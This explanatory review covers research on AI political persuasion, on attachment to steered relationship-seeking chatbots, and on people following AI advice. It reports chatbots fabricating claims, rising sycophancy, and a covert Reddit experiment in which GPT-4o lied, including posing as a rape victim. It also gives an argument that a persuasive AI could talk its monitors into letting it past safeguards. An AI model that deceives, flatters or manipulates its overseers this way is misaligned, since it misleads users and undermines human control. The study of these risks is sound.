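Lin and colleagues published their study in *Nature* on the same day that the AISI team's appeared in *Science*, and David Rand was a senior author of both. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The chatbots moved supporters of the other candidate by a few points out of 100, but accounts of the exact figures conflict. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, while Science News reports 2.3 points for that group and almost four for Harris voters moving toward Trump.

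Much of the press coverage focused on falsehoods. A column in The Star, *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), warned that chatbots were becoming less truthful as they became more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that neither study claims inaccurate information is more persuasive.

In the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) judged the chatbots "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". Science News quotes her describing their fabrications as a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic government, which is compatible with her first judgement because even a modest effect can be illegitimate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, worried that falsehoods could favour one side. Nature Asia quotes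 them as saying that gaps in models' knowledge can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful.

The psychologist Tom Stafford thought the results were good news. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he argues that AI persuades as people do, with evidence and argument, and has no special power over the mind. He says that psychological tricks and personal data add little, and that voters also hear from the other side. If chatbots lie, he expects people to stop trusting them. He adds that books full of lies have existed for thousands of years, and nobody has been able to use them to persuade everyone of anything.

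People may not notice false claims. In the contests with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out, as Rand told AIhub for *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

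Listeners become more sceptical when someone gives them a reason to be, even a poor one. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics, with instructions to stay truthful. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The warning made them argue back more, which made them harder to persuade of views that most economists hold. Political attacks on chatbots may therefore limit the chatbots' influence without making anyone better informed.

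Stafford's argument is better supported when nobody has told the chatbot to take a side. The AISI team's study of chatbots as a source of political information (Luettgau and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) found that talking with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that even persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, if its claims are more accurate than the advocacy they would otherwise have heard. In their contests, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

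### Does it matter outside experiments?

AISI acknowledges that the real-world impact is uncertain. The main reason for doubt is that researchers pay participants to listen. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder.

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot by running an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or fewer than 1 in 100. At that rate, showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and an estimated 57,000 votes, even if the conversations were as persuasive as those in the experiments.

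The same study produced a widely cited estimate that chatbots can win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. Simon repeats a nearly identical range as a sign that AI has made persuasion cheap. But the comparison depends on the researchers' assumption that chatbots would keep their full experimental effect in real life, while advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote and make chatbots several times more expensive.

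Better models change this only a little. In 2025 the Yale researchers found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported that newer chatbots were more persuasive than advertisements, increasing support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. An effect about 50% larger doesn't make up for losing 99% of the audience.

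In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no sign that AI had swayed the US midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied. If each person who replied had moved by 12.9 points, as in the AISI contests, the average voter on the list would have moved by 0.2 points.

Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls predicted, but advertisements differ from conversations with an AI, and polls miss for many reasons. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which described five operations, none of which had reached a real audience. That report dates from 2024, before most of the models in the contests existed. Together, this evidence suggests that AI persuasion has not yet had a large effect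 on elections, though an effect of about a point in a close race would be very hard to detect.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' argument. They expect that a message's reach will often matter more than its persuasiveness, and say that a 14-minute text conversation would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

Forethought's essays express the most concern of these responses, but their view of the present is similar. In October 2026, Linch placed AI's real-world persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median human and the median professional, using a broad definition of persuasion that includes deception, building relationships and starting movements. Linch gave the absence of visible effects more weight than the experimental results.

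However, Linch also suspects that experiments understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. One Zurich team broke that rule by secretly using GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts reportedly did better than 98% of users, and they told lies, such as pretending to be a rape victim. In an OpenAI test that relied on people's ratings of written arguments, the same model had done better than only 78%. The comparison is loose, since ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes minds. The forum's readers had also come looking for arguments, so the experiment didn't show that AI can get people's attention in the first place.

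In December, Linch (2026) argued in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon be substantially better than the most persuasive humans, and that this ability would be important in many of the most likely ways for AI to take control from people. Little of the evidence from elections applies to this risk. A campaign needs the attention of millions of people who would rather be doing something else. Attention would be much less of an obstacle for a model trying to get around its safeguards, because it might need to convince only a few employees whose job is to read what it writes. But employees watching for manipulation may be much harder to persuade than survey volunteers, and the contests did not include anyone like them.

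Linch has since become somewhat less concerned about persuasion in particular. According to a note added to the December essay, most of it was written before new evidence emerged about how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, and leans toward seeing a pause in AI development as the higher priority.

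## Do people become attached to AI, and what could follow from it?

Most of the persuasion experiments measured the effect of a single conversation. But many people talk with the same chatbot every day, and some come to treat it as a friend. Over months, a chatbot could influence these people by changing what they want from it, even without arguing for anything.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) treats such relationships as a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Developers usually specify or demonstrate what people want, then give the model feedback on how well it delivers. This assumes that people's goals are stable and form independently of the AI. But if someone confides in a chatbot every evening, the conversations may change their goals, and their reactions will shape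 what the chatbot does. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

Suppose a man moves to a new city, knows nobody, and starts talking to a chatbot after work. It is funny, patient and always available, and he gives every conversation the top rating. Six months later he still knows nobody, partly because he hasn't felt lonely enough in the evenings to go out. A developer who trained the chatbot on his ratings would conclude that it was serving him well.

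One objection is that this approach is paternalistic. If the man's ratings don't determine what is good for him, somebody else has to decide, probably the company that sells the chatbot. He may also have been miserable on those evenings without the chatbot. One reply is that training on ratings isn't neutral either, since it favours what he enjoys now over what he might want for himself next year. The developer could ask him about his longer-term goals instead, but this only partly solves the problem, because after six months the chatbot may have influenced those too.

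### Setting a chatbot's warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people talk regularly with a chatbot that behaves like a friend. They wanted to vary one trait, relationship-seeking, in small steps. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, gradually reveals things about "itself" and acts invested in the user.

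The researchers set the level of this trait with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A steering vector *v* is another list of the same length. Researchers multiply it by a number λ, which sets the strength, and add the result to the original list *h* at one layer, so the next layer receives *h* + λ*v*. A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative one makes it colder and more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged.

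To find the vector *v*, the researchers used AI models to write about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. A training algorithm then adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. Training left the 70 billion parameters of the underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.1, unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, higher values of λ made the chatbot seem steadily more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

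Telling a model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but participants could have undone the instruction by asking the model to stop. In simulated conversations where users made such requests, models with written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely moved. However, this test used steering multipliers of ±1.5, while the trial went no further than ±1, where steering may be easier to override.

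Steering also changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% between the two extreme settings, so some of the trial's effects may come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than befriending them. Users may have some control over this, because AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the model is.

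### The month-long trial

Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of those who started reached the final session.

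Another 1,506 people had just one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The two groups total 3,534 people, which is the figure of roughly 3,500 given in Gausen's talk. The figure of about 2,000 in AISI's 2026 summary covers only the month-long group.

The table shows how much higher people's ratings were with relationship-seeking chatbots (the two positive settings) than with relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative settings). All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

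| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---:|
| The AI is engaging | 7.4 |
| The AI is likeable | 5.4 |
| The AI is helpful | 0.2 |
| I feel understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| I am sad when the week's conversations end | 6.0 |
| I rely on the AI | 2.7 |
| I am comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| I am likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
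| AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| AI really is conscious or has feelings | 4.9 |

Only the difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. Memory had surprisingly little effect on most outcomes, although people clearly noticed whether their chatbot remembered them. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking chatbots seemed 13.2 points more personalised.

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Slightly more than half of this narrowing came from the cold chatbots' ratings, which rose by 0.19 points per session. The warm chatbots' ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month.

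People's sadness about the conversations ending, the researchers' main measure of attachment, rose by an average of 1.9 points per week. It rose about 0.9 points per week faster with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones.

Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The paid study, which 93% of them said they enjoyed, was also ending, and some of the sadness may have been about that. This can't explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots, because the study was ending for both groups, but it could explain much of the rise over time.

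Gausen summarised the result as liking going down while wanting goes up. The evidence for wanting is this sadness and what people said about their future plans, since the researchers didn't observe whether anyone went on to use a companion app. Other signs of closeness fell. People felt less understood each week, by 1.7 points on average, and the decline was faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

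### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, as did engagement, the sense of having a friend, and interest in future AI companionship. At λ = 1 the chatbot was less appealing, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes or talks about its childhood may remind users that it isn't human.

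To place commercial chatbots on this scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking increased by about 0.95 points per year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, which by this estimate is more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the setting that produced the most attachment. The setting where attachment peaks is known only approximately, because the trial tested five settings. Newer models may also have moved in either direction.

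Kirk and colleagues think ordinary training could push models toward this peak. Developers often collect ratings after single conversations, when people find relationship-seeking most attractive. Their results suggest that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month and underestimate how much they will like a more businesslike one.

### Effects on wellbeing

The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the results into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a fairly small benefit or harm is unlikely for the average participant.

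People felt better right after talking with a warm chatbot, by about 2.5 points more than with a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation made more difference. People who discussed their emotions and personal lives relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

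The emotional conversations did not necessarily harm participants. People who had them were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who had discussed politics were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the emotional conversations as a possible missed opportunity. But they did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and it isn't obvious why debating policy with a chatbot for a month would improve anyone's emotional health. The safer conclusion is that emotional conversations brought no lasting benefit. This applies to a general-purpose chatbot used by the general population, and a system built for therapy might do better.

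### The farewell test

What people say about their feelings can be unreliable, so the researchers also gave participants a choice at the end of the study. They said the servers would be shut down, and participants could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay.

Of those who had talked to the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it once. Those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness about the conversations ending, averaging 66 points against 36 for the rest, which suggests that politeness was not their only reason.

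However, 28% is a high rate for people who had used a chatbot for less than an hour, so politeness or curiosity probably explains many of the goodbyes. The comparison between one session and a month is also not randomised. Moderately warm chatbots received the most goodbyes, but warm ones as a group did not receive significantly more than cold ones, because people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

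### Does this amount to dependence?

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, which means being driven to seek it. In severe addiction, people keep pursuing something they no longer like much, even though it is damaging their lives.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern by checking whether each participant's liking and wanting went up or down over the month. They found that 23% came to like the chatbot less but want it more, which they call a signal of "dependency formation". The pattern was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots, with about one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who had political conversations with a cold one.

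"Dependence" is too strong a word for this finding. The main classification uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose sadness rose slightly in the last week counts the same as someone who became distraught. Participants also didn't have to give up sleep, work or friends to take part, and they talked to the chatbot on a schedule, for money, so the trial could not show whether anyone would struggle to stop.

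Kirk and colleagues write that severe dependency involves continuing despite harm, which they did not find, and suggest that the more likely problem is chatbots taking time away from healthier activities. "Attachment" describes their results well if the word includes fairly weak attachments. The trial provides little evidence about the people most at risk, because a sample of the general population contains few of them, and the average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously affected.

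### Emotional use in ordinary life

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes a survey of 2,028 UK adults, separate from the experiment. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product made for companionship.

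Participants filled in this same survey before the month-long trial, so it is not independent evidence of how common emotional use is. The sample matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity, but it came from an online research panel and consisted of people who had signed up to talk with an AI every weekday, so they may well use AI more than the average adult. The 33% also includes both people who asked ChatGPT for sympathy once and people with an AI partner, which makes the daily figure more informative about attachment.

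AISI also studied a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million members for users of Character.AI, which lets people talk with fictional characters. During one outage, users posted at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities. Others asked for support.

The forum posts show how some heavy users, a group the trial mostly missed, react when they lose access without warning. They don't show how common these reactions are. People who weren't bothered had no reason to post, some of the posts may be jokes, and an outage at any popular service would make its forum busier. AISI also can't tell whether the chatbot caused these users' distress or had been relieving it. The posts are the closest thing AISI has to evidence of clinical withdrawal, but they come from anonymous users whom no clinician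 assessed.

AISI intended to publish the report regularly, but the AISI blog had not announced a second edition by late October 2026.

### Advice, secrets and fraud

People can act on a chatbot's advice after a short conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing matters such as their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their wellbeing.

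The 75% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People may say they followed advice when they didn't, and chatbots often recommend things people already intended to do and might have done anyway, such as exercising more or talking to their boss.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. It also cites findings that repeated exposure to AI can affect people's satisfaction with their social lives.

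People who confide in a chatbot may also reveal things they would rather keep to themselves. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, people were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with every version of the chatbot, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average. The team has separately tested whether AI can infer what someone is trying to hide. In its hidden-information game, people guessed correctly 53% of the time, the best standard model about 57%, and an open model with additional training up to 74%.

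If the game has two possible answers, like the gender-guessing game in AISI's research agenda, random guessing would score 50%. People did barely better than that, and the best standard model did only slightly better than people. Gausen's description of AI as superhuman at extracting secrets is therefore much more impressive when applied to the specially trained model. As with persuasion, someone could train an open model to do this.

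AISI infers that these abilities could together help fraudsters. A romance scammer, for example, has to win a stranger's affection, find out how much money they have and what they are afraid of, and persuade them to send money. A chatbot that did all three could keep thousands of such relationships going at once. This is plausible, but the team tested attachment and guessing in separate experiments, and a model that is good at each might not be good at combining them. Victims might also become suspicious when a new friend asks for money.

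The relationship-seeking trial may provide a partial test. Every week, participants also discussed with the chatbot whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, as well as moral dilemmas. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish those results separately. Because they assigned the level of warmth at random, they should be able to tell whether a friendlier chatbot is better at persuading people to donate.
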